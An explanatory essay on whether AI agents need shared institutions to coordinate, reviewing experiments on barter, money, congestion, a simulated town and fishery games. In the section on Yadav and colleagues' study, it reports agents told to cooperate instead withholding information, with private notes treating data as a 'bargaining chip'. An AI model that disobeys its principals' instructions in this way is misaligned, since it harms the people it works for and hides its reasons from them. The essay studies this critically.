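# Do AI agents need a new institutional layer to coordinate, and what would it have to do?

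## What a coordination layer is, and why its need is disputed

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps to carry out a task. People and companies now use agents to search, buy, write code and negotiate, and the other party is increasingly an agent working for someone else. Researchers disagree about what it takes for these dealings to go well. Some expect better models to be enough, given existing laws and technical standards. Others think that agents need shared institutions, and that someone will have to build them deliberately.

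Suppose a restaurant chain needs 200 chairs before it opens a new branch in March. Its AI agent contacts a furniture maker's agent, and the two have to agree on a delivery date, a price, and who pays if the chairs never arrive. The chain and the maker are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. *The Coasean singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2026) includes this relation in its definition of an AI agent. Anthropic, one of the large AI developers, has already explored a marketplace with agents on both sides in an experiment called *Project Deal*.

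The delivery date is mostly a problem of coordination, which means fitting separate agents' actions together so that the joint result works. Neither side cares much whether the lorry comes on Tuesday or Wednesday, as long as somebody is there to open the door. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses Malone and Crowston's older definition of coordination as managing interdependencies between activities. For example, one task may need the output of another, or two tasks may draw on the same budget or have to happen at related times. The definition deliberately leaves out what each party wants for itself.

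The parties' interests matter when they set the price, and again if another buyer offers the maker more for the same chairs in February. Delivering as promised would then cost the maker money. If its agent delivers even though it would suffer no harm from breaking the deal, it is cooperating, which means acting for the benefit of others or the group when one's own reward does not require it. If it delivers because the contract contains a stiff penalty, self-interest is enough to explain the delivery. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call both cases cooperation. In their traffic example, drivers coordinate by choosing a side of the road and cooperate by staying on it when overtaking would save time. The difference between the two reasons for delivering matters because only the penalty depends on something outside the agent.

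That something is an institution, a lasting set of rules, roles and consequences that shapes how participants deal with one another. Courts are institutions, and so are marketplaces that expel sellers who cheat. Expulsion is a sanction, a consequence for breaking the institution's rules. A protocol is only an agreed format and sequence for messages or transactions. It lets the chain's agent read the maker's offer correctly, but it cannot make the maker honour the offer. A coordination layer would join protocols and institutions into shared systems, outside the individual models, through which agents find one another, make binding agreements, pay, and hold one another to account. For the chairs, it might consist of a directory of suppliers, an account that holds the payment until delivery, an arbiter, and a means of attribution, which links an action to the agent that took it and to a responsible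 principal.

### One principal or several

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from applying evidence from one setting to another that has little in common with it. In the simplest setting, a single principal runs all the agents, often through an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that sees the whole task and assigns parts of it to others. Gas Town, a framework by the programmer Steve Yegge, runs many coding agents this way and uses graphs to track which tasks depend on others. Because the agents share a principal, none of them has to prove whom it works for, and the principal's software can reassign agents that get in each other's way.

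Structure outside the model can still help. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment in which an agent had to divide a project's budget among other agents. In early tests, agents could predict which tasks would need more resources but were less reliable at turning that prediction into the best split. When a conventional optimisation algorithm made the split from the agent's estimates, the project kept more of the quality it would have had with unlimited money, and the advantage grew as the budget shrank. The structure can also work without a central controller. In a system described in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, a few market-like rules determine which agents contribute at each stage of a task. But one team can install either structure without anyone else's consent, so we can't learn much from these cases about the restaurant and the furniture maker.

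AI agents may fail to coordinate even when their principals have compatible aims, such as the owners of two driverless cars who both want to avoid a crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) demonstrates this on a small scale. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The extra failures arose because each model had learned a convention incompatible with the other's. The models are old and the sample is small, and a stronger model might notice the mismatch and announce which way it will pull. But that takes time, which drivers facing an ambulance may not have.

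In the third setting, the principals' aims at least partly conflict. The chain and the maker both want a deal but disagree about the price, and either may later want to get out of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that miscoordination between agents with the same goal, as in the previous setting, should tend to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict may instead get worse, because a more capable agent can also better pursue its principal's interest at the other's expense.

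The case for a coordination layer is therefore strongest when the agents act for several principals, because nobody has authority over all the agents. If the principals' aims are compatible, a published convention may be nearly all they need, because no one gains by breaking it. Principals with conflicting aims also need records, sanctions and somebody to settle disputes.

### The optimistic argument

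A restaurant chain could employ its own carpenters or hire outside ones. The choice depends partly on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much about how economies are organised. A firm buys work from outsiders when these costs are low and does it itself when they are high, under a single management that is the human counterpart of the orchestrator.

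Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent could ask four hundred suppliers for a quote where an employee might ask four. Agents can also start negotiating months early and hold many negotiations at once, so the standard assumption that negotiators are impatient because their time is scarce may not hold for them. Agents could also make some neglected market designs practical. One is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure economists have long known, which leaves no worker and employer who would both prefer each other to the match they got. It requires everybody to rank a great many options, which people find exhausting and agents might do for them.

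Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The essay starts from another of Coase's ideas, that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. Suppose your child has asthma. Your agent broadcasts a fee for diesel trucks to enter your street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour, then either pays or reroutes the truck. For sums too small to justify a lawsuit, automated escrow (a third party holds the money until both sides have performed) and reputation systems would enforce the deal. Krier argues that governments regulate such things with blunt bans mainly because millions of people could never find each other and negotiate. If agents can do this for them, much of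 the justification for central control goes away.

Krier's account still leaves a large role for institutions, with the state becoming a "framework guarantor." Existing law and democratic politics would decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or truckers start with a right to the road, which affects who ends up richer. If the trucking company refuses to pay the fee, a court must be able to make it pay.

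Another problem is that when a developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes "a new secondary layer of institutions", which can be voluntary. Homeowners form a bargaining club, each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says homeowners gain nothing by inflating their figures, because everyone receives the same clearing price. I do not think that is true for every member. If all must agree, the common price has to reach the highest figure, so the owner who enters it can raise the price by inflating it.

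Another of Krier's remedies is a recurring fee, set as a percentage of the price an owner claims. But an owner who stays out of the club is unlikely to pay the fee voluntarily, so someone with authority has to levy it.

Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded about the prospect. Some transaction costs are useful. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person, even though each applicant acted sensibly. The likely remedy is to reintroduce a cost, such as a charge for each post on a social network. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents that crawl their pages. Cheap agents also make it easier for one party to pose as many. On this view, whether the gains materialise depends on how people design the markets.

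Lower coordination costs might not favour markets over firms, because agents lower the cost of managing work inside a firm as well as the cost of dealing with outsiders. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which falling organisational costs shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active in many industries. In such an economy, more coordination would take place under a single principal, and a layer between principals would have less to do.

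### The argument for building institutions

The opposing argument appears in many versions. Its core is this:

1. Agents with different principals can coordinate reliably only if they share rules, can tell whom they are dealing with, and have a reason to keep their agreements.
2. Shared rules, identities and incentives are not properties of any single model.
3. Improving each model does not supply them, unless the improved models create them or find a way to do without.
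4. So better models need not bring better coordination.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition. A model may know that people drive on the left in some countries, but whether the other car will keep left depends on its driver. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, accordingly defines institutions as externally specified rules about who may see and report what, which reports count, how the shared record changes, and how it reaches whoever makes the decision. This definition excludes the parameters of individual models.

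Premise 1 is empirical, and the evidence for it comes mostly from human history. Hadfield and Koh observe that voluntary trade presupposes property, contract and agency law, and that states had to create even personal identity in the legal sense. Companies must register before they can sue or be sued, which is part of why strangers are willing to sign contracts with them. AI agents have no comparable registration system. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. If the instruction was only "furnish the restaurant", it is hard to say whether an extravagant order for chairs fell within that authority.

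An agent's identity is also less stable than a person's. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) notes that developers can copy, branch and fine-tune agents. If the maker's agent has a good record and the maker then retrains it, the chain cannot know how well that record still predicts the agent's behavior.

But agents may have ways of coordinating that people lack, and these count against premise 1. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's source code. Such programs can sustain mutual cooperation without a court, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. For example, a program can cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, so a player who changes its program to cheat loses the other's cooperation. The players do need assurance that the code they read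 is the code that runs, and rival firms may need some shared infrastructure to provide it.

Most of the dispute is about the exception in premise 3. Han tested part of it by varying the model and the rules separately. In one task, 16 cards each held a clue to which of 12 answers was right. Four workers, all running a small model, received four different cards each, and a rule checked their transcripts against the cards and pooled them in a table. This arrangement beat a model almost nine times as large, with the same number of calls but without the table, by 58 percentage points, because even a stronger model cannot use evidence it never receives. In three other tasks, however, DeepSeek V3.2 did much better with working rules than with deliberately broken ones, while the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better. Han's explanation is that Sonnet could do the same job directly from the raw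 material.

So a stronger model can make an institution redundant, at least when the institution's job is to organise information the model already has. These results are weaker evidence about cases where interests conflict. Han found in a simulation that sanctions achieved nothing when nobody could observe violations. But when actual language models could misreport for private gain, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no cheating for an institution to prevent.

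### Three strengths of the claim

People who say agents "need institutions" may mean any of three things, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that capable agents will often fail to coordinate without suitable institutions. A single well-made experiment can support this claim for the models and task it tests. For example, Rohit and Imas found in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* that trading agents did not invent money. Krier could accept this claim without giving up anything important.

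A stronger claim is that coordination requires deliberate design. Agents' failure to coordinate in a short experiment does not establish this, since human institutions also took a long time to develop. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) raises the possibility that agent societies will form their own institutions out of scarcity and dependence on shared resources. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise allow that organised groups of agents may emerge from markets as well as from a designer's plan, and add that copies of a single agent could coordinate centrally at very high bandwidth. Seeing institutions emerge in an experiment would be evidence against the claim, provided that the experimenters had not built them in beforehand. The Kempner Institute's example is mixed evidence because the division of labour emerged, but under market rules that researchers wrote.

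The strongest claim is that agents need a new layer because existing law, platforms and protocols will be inadequate even after some adaptation. *Governance by Design* (2026) goes furthest, calling for sixteen social institutions, including one to allocate capital and one to hold agents to their contracts and shared standards. The list comes from a sociological theory of what human societies require, and showing that agents require the same would take a further argument. ARIA, a British public research funder, shares Krier's hopes about transaction costs, but its *Scaling Trust* (2026) proposes building the trust infrastructure they depend on. Agreement on what to build is still uneven. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is strongest on attribution, where developers increasingly use identity credentials made for agents.

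This last claim requires evidence that agents do better with new institutions than with suitably amended versions of the ones we already have, not just better than with none. Existing institutions can be adapted a great deal. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, for example, extended old rules on defective goods to software and its updates. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that such adjustments, rather than wholly new frameworks, may become the main legal means of influencing AI.

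## Trading agents that failed to invent money

Suppose money did not exist and the furniture maker wanted timber. The restaurant chain would have only meals to offer, so the maker's agent would turn it down. The chain could still get its chairs if it found a sawmill willing to trade timber for a few thousand lunches, and then traded the timber to the maker. The chain and the maker lack a double coincidence of wants, in which each trader has what the other wants. Money makes the coincidence unnecessary, because the maker can accept it from anybody and spend it at the sawmill.

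Software can search through far more potential trading partners than a person can, so perhaps AI agents could manage without money. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, and the economist Alex Imas tested this with a simple game of N agents and N goods. Each agent starts with its own good, wants a different one, and succeeds if it gets it. In every round, each agent submits one action in a structured format. Krishnan and Imas describe the agents as state of the art but don't name the models, so it is hard to judge how newer ones would compare.

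The researchers tried four sets of rules. Under plain barter, agents could only negotiate with one another. This worked for very small groups, but the success rate had dropped below 50% by 8 to 12 agents. Adding a central planner, a hub intended to give the group full knowledge of the market, improved results only slightly.

Next they let agents give one another IOUs, or promises to pay later. The anthropologist David Graeber had argued that IOUs once worked as a sort of money among people. If a baker owes you ten loaves and your neighbour trusts the baker, you can pay your neighbour with the baker's note. In the experiment a few trades took place, but the number did not grow with the market, and no IOU came into general use. When a reader of Strange Loop Canon asked where the agents had got stuck, Krishnan replied, "They never made the leap", at least not until someone told them outright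 that something was money and they should use it. Yet in conversation the same models could explain that a currency was the sensible solution.

Finally, the researchers gave the agents money and an exchange for posting bids and offers. The success rate rose to 100%, and the work required grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

### Why barter gets harder in a crowd

Some arithmetic illustrates the difference, although it does not describe the agents' actual negotiations. N agents make N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from eight agents to twelve raises the number of pairs from 28 to 66. The number of possible three-way groups grows even faster, from 56 to 220. If all the agents trade through an exchange, each needs only one link, so the number of links rises from eight to twelve.

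Guthmann and Albrecht (2025), in *Market Microstructure and Informational Complexity*, reach a similar result in theory. Traders in a competitive market only have to know prices. Random search and bargaining need more information, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as the number of types of trader increases. Market makers, dealers who buy from sellers and sell to buyers, can prevent this.

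But the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. If eight agents sit in a ring and each wants the good that the next one holds, no two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, yet seven swaps are enough to satisfy everyone. Agent 1 swaps with agent 2 and gets what it wants. Agent 2 now holds good 1, which it has no use for, and swaps it with agent 3 for the good it wants. The swaps continue around the ring until good 1 reaches agent 8, the only agent that wants it. In each of the first six swaps, an agent accepts good 1 only to pass it on, so good 1 serves as money.

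A short conventional program could find those seven swaps from a list of what everyone holds and wants, so the central planner's poor result is the most puzzling of the four. If the planner had such a list, neither missing information nor a hard calculation explains the failure. Perhaps the planner produced a bad plan, which would call for a better algorithm. Or perhaps the agents did not carry out a good plan, in which case the system needs some way of making them comply.

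### What the ready-made exchange leaves open

The last condition gave the agents a common unit of value, a single place to trade and a procedure for bids and offers all at once. Nobody tested money without an exchange, or an exchange where a program matched barter offers, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

Price movements probably don't explain why the exchange worked. The economist Friedrich Hayek valued prices because they change with conditions, so people can learn what is scarce without knowing why. But in the eight-agent run that Rohit and Imas describe, prices stayed fixed while the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages. They acknowledge that their exchange ran without problems, whereas a real one might run short of buyers or computing power.

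The agents could not build an exchange of their own because they were limited to one action per round, in a format the researchers had chosen. A current coding agent with ordinary tools could write a matching program in minutes and invite the others to enter what they have and what they want. In this game the others would have had little reason to refuse, since everyone could end up satisfied. It would be harder if the agents' interests conflicted, because traders would want to know who controls the program and whether it favours its owner.

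The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that agents can know what money is and still fail to adopt it in a short game. Krishnan and Imas go further, writing that agents "still appear to require top-down institutions" for an efficient market. But agents in the real economy do not start from barter. The furniture maker's agent can quote a price in dollars, so it doesn't need to invent a currency. It is more likely to lack permission to use a bank account. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents need anything beyond the money people already have.

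Krishnan has since made the point more cautiously. *Homo Agenticus*, Strange Loop Canon's list of lessons from several such experiments, says money "might still matter" for agents because it replaces many messy negotiations with one shared signal. Krishnan also describes agents as "autarkic by default", meaning they prefer to finish a job alone rather than trade, ask or wait. If so, part of the barter failure may be a habit from training that developers could change without building an institution.

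### Simpler agents that did find money

Far cruder software has learned to use money without anyone telling it to. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds a 1990 experiment by the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent. It has three types of agent and three goods:

| Type of agent | Wants | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 1 | good 2 |
| 2 | good 2 | good 3 |
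| 3 | good 3 | good 1 |

When one agent has the good another wants, it never wants the good the other produces. Each agent can store one unit of one good, and good 1 has the lowest storage cost. In every period, the program pairs the agents at random, and each agent decides whether to offer a swap and then whether to consume the good it holds.

These agents have no knowledge of economics. Each type has a list of rules, such as "if I hold good 3 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade", and a score for every rule. When several rules fit the situation, the agent follows the one with the highest score. An agent earns a reward when it consumes its type's preferred good, and the reward raises the score of the consumption rule it followed. That rule passes part of its score to the trading rule used just before it, and the trading rule passes part of its own score to the consumption rule used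 in the previous period. Over many periods, these transfers raise the scores of rules for trades that brought no immediate reward.

Type 2 agents eventually learn to accept good 1, which they never consume, and trade it to type 1 agents for good 2. The language-model agents did not take this step with their IOUs. In another version, the simple agents even learn to accept tokens that have no use of their own.

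Agents therefore don't need greater intelligence to discover money, at least in a world this simple. The 1990 agents had many repetitions and a scoring system that changed their behaviour according to what had worked. One reader of Strange Loop Canon suggested that language models might similarly need to remember failed barters, have reputations that affect their ability to trade, and face deadlines. The 1990 design made the problem easier in two ways. Goods always traded one for one, so agents didn't have to haggle over quantities, and all agents of a type shared one set of rules, so each learned from the others' experience.

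Learning from rewards does not always lead to money. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents moved around a map and learned by trial and error to barter. Prices came to differ from place to place, so agents could profit by buying a good where its price was low and carrying it to where its price was high. But they adopted no currency. Even barter was hard to learn, because once an agent discovered the reward for consuming a good, it consumed the good whenever it could and had nothing left to trade.

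What agents stand to lose also seems to affect whether they deal with one another. *AI Agent Economics* placed groups of six agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, in worlds that lasted up to 25 days. Each agent had a stock of energy that shrank daily and with each call to its model, and an agent that ran out was permanently removed. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day. Without being told to lend or help one another, the agents made 20 loans across 24 such worlds and often sent energy to an agent that was about to run out.

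In another world, which had no puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and transferred nothing. In four worlds the researchers kept the puzzles but made energy purely symbolic, so agents could continue with none. The agents made 1 transfer in those worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. In the barter game, failing to get the right good had no comparable effect on what an agent could do next. But the agents in the puzzle worlds already had energy as a common currency and a tool for sending it, so they developed credit without having to invent money.

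*Economy of Minds* (2026) introduced the Kempner Institute's market-like system, which also starts with a supplied currency. Agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The system removes weak agents and produces altered versions of successful ones. This resembles how the 1990 experiment scored rules, except that selection here applies to whole agents.

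### When every customer has an agent

Agents can also harm a market by doing exactly what their principals want. Krishnan and Imas simulated such a case in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. Customers in the simulation look for contractors to do jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer has hidden weights for six contractor attributes, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a match is the weighted sum of the contractor's scores on those attributes, minus the cost of searching.

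How customers express their wishes can change which contractor a platform picks. In a made-up example, you give experience with old wood a weight of 0.8 and a low price a weight of 0.2. Contractor A scores 0.9 on experience and 0.3 on low price, and contractor B scores 0.4 and 1. A is then worth 0.78 to you and B 0.52. But if the platform's form is mostly about price, the platform may infer weights of 0.3 and 0.7. It will then rate A at 0.48 and B at 0.82, and send you B even though A suits you better.

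In the experiment, customers either filled in a standard form or described their wishes in free text, which a language model turned into estimated weights. Free text produced better matches. Most of the gain came from how the model interpreted the text, and follow-up questions added little, contrary to what the researchers expected.

Better information also changed which kind of market worked best. Under search, customers message contractors one after another until they find a match. Under central matching, the platform draws up the shortlist and pairs people on terms both accept. Search works better when customers find it hard to put what they want into words, because they can refine their requests as they go. Once the language model could extract those preferences from text, central matching beat search, provided that each message took enough of the customer's attention.

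Then the researchers gave every customer an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%.

These numbers imply that the overload cut the total number of replies by about four-fifths. Contractors had been answering 48 of every 100 requests. When requests rose fivefold, they answered only 2%, or 10 of every 500. Had they kept answering as many as before, the response rate would have been about 10%. The drop depends on how the simulation models overloaded contractors. Those in a real market might be affected much less, or might use cheap models to sort the requests.

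The flood of requests has the same cause as the glut of low-effort job applications that Shahidi and colleagues describe. A more capable agent would not necessarily send fewer requests, because holding back alone would mainly help its principal's rivals. Congestion is therefore stronger evidence that agents need shared rules than the barter game, where one agent with a good idea and a few tools might have solved the problem for everyone.

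When Strange Loop Canon added money and an exchange, prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Customers could show how strongly they wanted a contractor by what they were willing to pay, and they no longer had to message as many contractors. Limiting the number of requests per customer might also have reduced the flood of requests, although it would treat desperate and curious customers alike. An existing platform such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers, could adopt either remedy. A new institution would be more useful where requests come from everywhere and no platform controls the contractors' inboxes.

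### A town where prices hardly moved

Krishnan and Imas fixed both of their markets by adding money and prices. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied agents that had both from the start. They simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a Nepalese tourist town, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and covered two simulated weeks. The simulation recorded every rupee, so the researchers could trace where the money went.

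Some runs had few tourists, and others had twelve times as many. The extra tourists multiplied business revenue by 4.62, because 50% more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, which could be due to chance. Wages were 90% of revenue in the quiet runs and 20% in the busy ones. In both, owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on the town's menus.

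Money given directly to the agents did not circulate either. In separate runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of it. They each spent about 200 rupees extra, or 4% of the gift, while human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The experiment's design explains some of this. Menus began with set prices, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the agents' reluctance to change prices from the stickiness built into the design. A human café owner might also leave prices unchanged for two weeks. The researchers also did not test reminding owners that they could raise wages when a shift sold out. They say their main claim would fail if a reminder alone made wages respond.

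Two weeks may also be too short to judge. The correlation between an agent's starting and final wealth rank was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 in runs of twelve weeks, and 0.75 in the only run of 26 weeks. The ranking changed too slowly for a two-week run to show much of it. A short barter game could likewise wrongly suggest that agents would never adopt money.

When the researchers replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b under the same rules, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth was 23% lower. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Both models are small by current standards. Stronger ones might set prices and wages quite differently, so these results can't show that the problem would persist with better models.

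The town's agents also failed to adapt to a rule that the platform did enforce. They constantly invited one another to talk, and about 97% of Qwen's invitations failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The platform clearly gave this reason in an error message that appeared 3,894 times in one run, but the agents showed no detectable shift away from inviting. Likewise, a charge for each message would not have relieved the crowded contractors if their customers' agents had ignored it.

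## Agents that withheld help that cost them nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help one another when they are instructed to and lose nothing by doing so.

In the experiment, ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as the budget of Department 3, and each agent starts with its own share of them. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, so an agent knows whom to ask. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Each completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. The sender of a piece earns nothing. But the instructions tell all the agents to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue, so an agent that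 follows them should send whatever the others ask for.

To find out how well a group could do, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, grants every request and submits every task it can. Each task takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit the result. Each agent has two tasks at a time, so in 20 rounds ten agents can complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread, and an agent sometimes already holds everything a new task requires.

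Yadav and colleagues treat 204 tasks as the ceiling, but the rules seem to permit almost twice as many, because agents can send pieces that nobody has requested. If they all sent everything to everyone in round 1, each could submit two tasks in each of the other 19 rounds, for a group total of 380. A score of 100% therefore means that a group matched a sensible routine, and a group could in principle do better.

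None of the eight models matched even the routine's performance. Over five runs each, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79% of that performance and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 50%, while the more capable o3 averaged only 17%.

### Unwilling or unable

A group can score badly because its agents ask for the wrong pieces, forget to submit finished work, or don't send what others need. To tell these causes apart, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange at a time.

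With automated requests, the software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decided whether to reply. With automated replies, the software truthfully granted every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

With no automation, o3 scored 17%. With requests automated, it scored 15%, so a failure to ask did not hold the group back. Automating the replies raised the score to 95%, so the agents could ask for the right pieces and submit the results. The remaining explanation is that agents did not send what others asked for, or sent it too late.

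| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem to o3. Its agents mostly sent what the software asked for, but they were bad at asking.

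The method does not completely separate the two causes. Automating requests should not make a group worse, yet o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%. Perhaps the agents could not keep up with so many requests. It is also odd to call o3-mini's agents unwilling, since they granted 95% of requests when requests were not automated.

Refusals don't fully explain o3's low score either. GPT-5-mini's agents granted a smaller share of requests than o3's did, 45% against 60%, and still completed more than twice as many tasks. A large difference was that o3's agents submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, compared with 95% for GPT-5-mini's. They were able to submit tasks, since they submitted every such task once replies were automatic. They may have lost track of tasks that were ready to submit while negotiating, as they exchanged 29 messages per completed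 task and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents exchanged three.

The agents' notes suggest that o3 was negotiating. Each turn, an agent wrote private notes that the others could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip." Holding out for a swap might raise an agent's own revenue if the others give in, but it delays the group.

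The notes may justify the agents' choices without showing what caused them, because the agents wrote each note after listing their actions for the turn. The notes from o3-mini contained almost no such phrases, so bargaining does not explain why its score collapsed when requests were automatic.

### Three cheap remedies

The researchers next tried to improve the groups' performance without changing the models. One prompt told agents to follow three steps: request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. This raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157, DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166, and o3's from 34 to 63. It added little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already close to following the procedure.

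Another remedy paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. This helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output to 100 tasks, still only half of what the simple program achieves. GPT-5-mini gained 75% and DeepSeek-R1 47%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Yadav and colleagues describe the incentive as small, at 10% of a task's value, but a task that needs four pieces from other agents generates $4,000 in payments, which a real company would have to fund.

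They conclude that explicit procedures help agents that lack competence and payments help agents that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this neatly, because it gained more from the procedure than from the payment, even though its 95% score with automatic replies suggests that its problem was willingness. Perhaps its agents had not understood that "cooperate" meant answering requests promptly.

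The last remedy hid the agents' revenues from one another. GPT-4.1-mini went from 12 tasks to 25, GPT-5-mini gained 49% and o3 gained 22%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 15%, though its results varied enough that this could be chance. The researchers also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, so hiding revenues may not have caused the changes.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, the model GPT Sol 5.6 was more willing to give up tasks it preferred when its actions were public. A company might therefore do best to publish how often its agents answer requests while hiding what they earn.

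None of these remedies needs a new layer between companies, because all ten agents work for the same principal. But the restaurant chain cannot edit the furniture maker's prompt. It could offer to pay for information, though both sides would then need a way to check that the information is correct.

### Fishing companies that cut back at different times

When agents share a fishery, each one loses by holding back, because others may catch the fish it leaves. Fishbanks is a classroom game about this problem. Each company decides how many boats to send out, and the fish recover slowly. John Sterman of MIT has run the game with human teams for more than thirty years, and the teams usually overfished until the stock collapsed.

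*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes a version at the MIT Media Lab with six identical AI agents, each trying to maximise its catch over 35 rounds. The agents told one another what they had decided and why, but they still drove the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200 within a few rounds, and it ended at 29. Most eventually cut back, but at different times, and a single agent that kept fishing hard could undo a recovery. An agent could correctly judge that the stock needed rest without knowing when the others would cut back.

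In a second version, the agents used the Ripple Effect Protocol, a coordination layer introduced in a paper of the same name (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Each agent sends its decision along with a statement of how that decision would change in other circumstances. For example, a company might say it would keep its fleet small if the others did the same. Software running beside each agent combines the statements into a few figures, such as a sustainable quota, which the agent uses in its next decision. There is no central controller and no penalty for overfishing.

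These agents overfished just as badly at first, but later they cut back at roughly the same time. The stock ended at 701. They also caught more fish in total (4,480 compared with 3,454) and made more money ($44,100 compared with $25,324).

The experiment never varied the agents' reasoning ability, so it cannot establish Chopra's conclusion that better reasoning does not solve the problem. Chopra also doesn't name the model in the article. An earlier run by Chopra and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with 12 agents over eight seasons. In that run, the protocol kept the stock above a critical level for two more seasons but did not prevent its collapse.

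The protocol may also have helped by giving the agents a hint about the solution, since its designers chose a sustainable quota as the figure to share. A useful comparison would put the same hint in the prompts of agents that only exchange messages. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example of what a prompt can achieve. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100. The prompt tells them to work out first whether they are competing for the same resource. In the example, each agent then takes 10 tons, leaving 50 to grow back to 100, and nobody has to propose a quota. But these agents know the size of the stock and how fast it grows, whereas Fishbanks agents have to judge a recovery from delayed signs.

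Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents are not malicious. A company could promise to limit its fishing, wait for the others to cut back, and then send out all its boats. Preventing that would require records of who fished and probably sanctions, and the protocol provides neither.

### Whether more capable models cooperate more

Yadav and colleagues compared each model's output with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The correlation was 0.16, which they take to show that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The gap between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can do worse, but not how often this happens.

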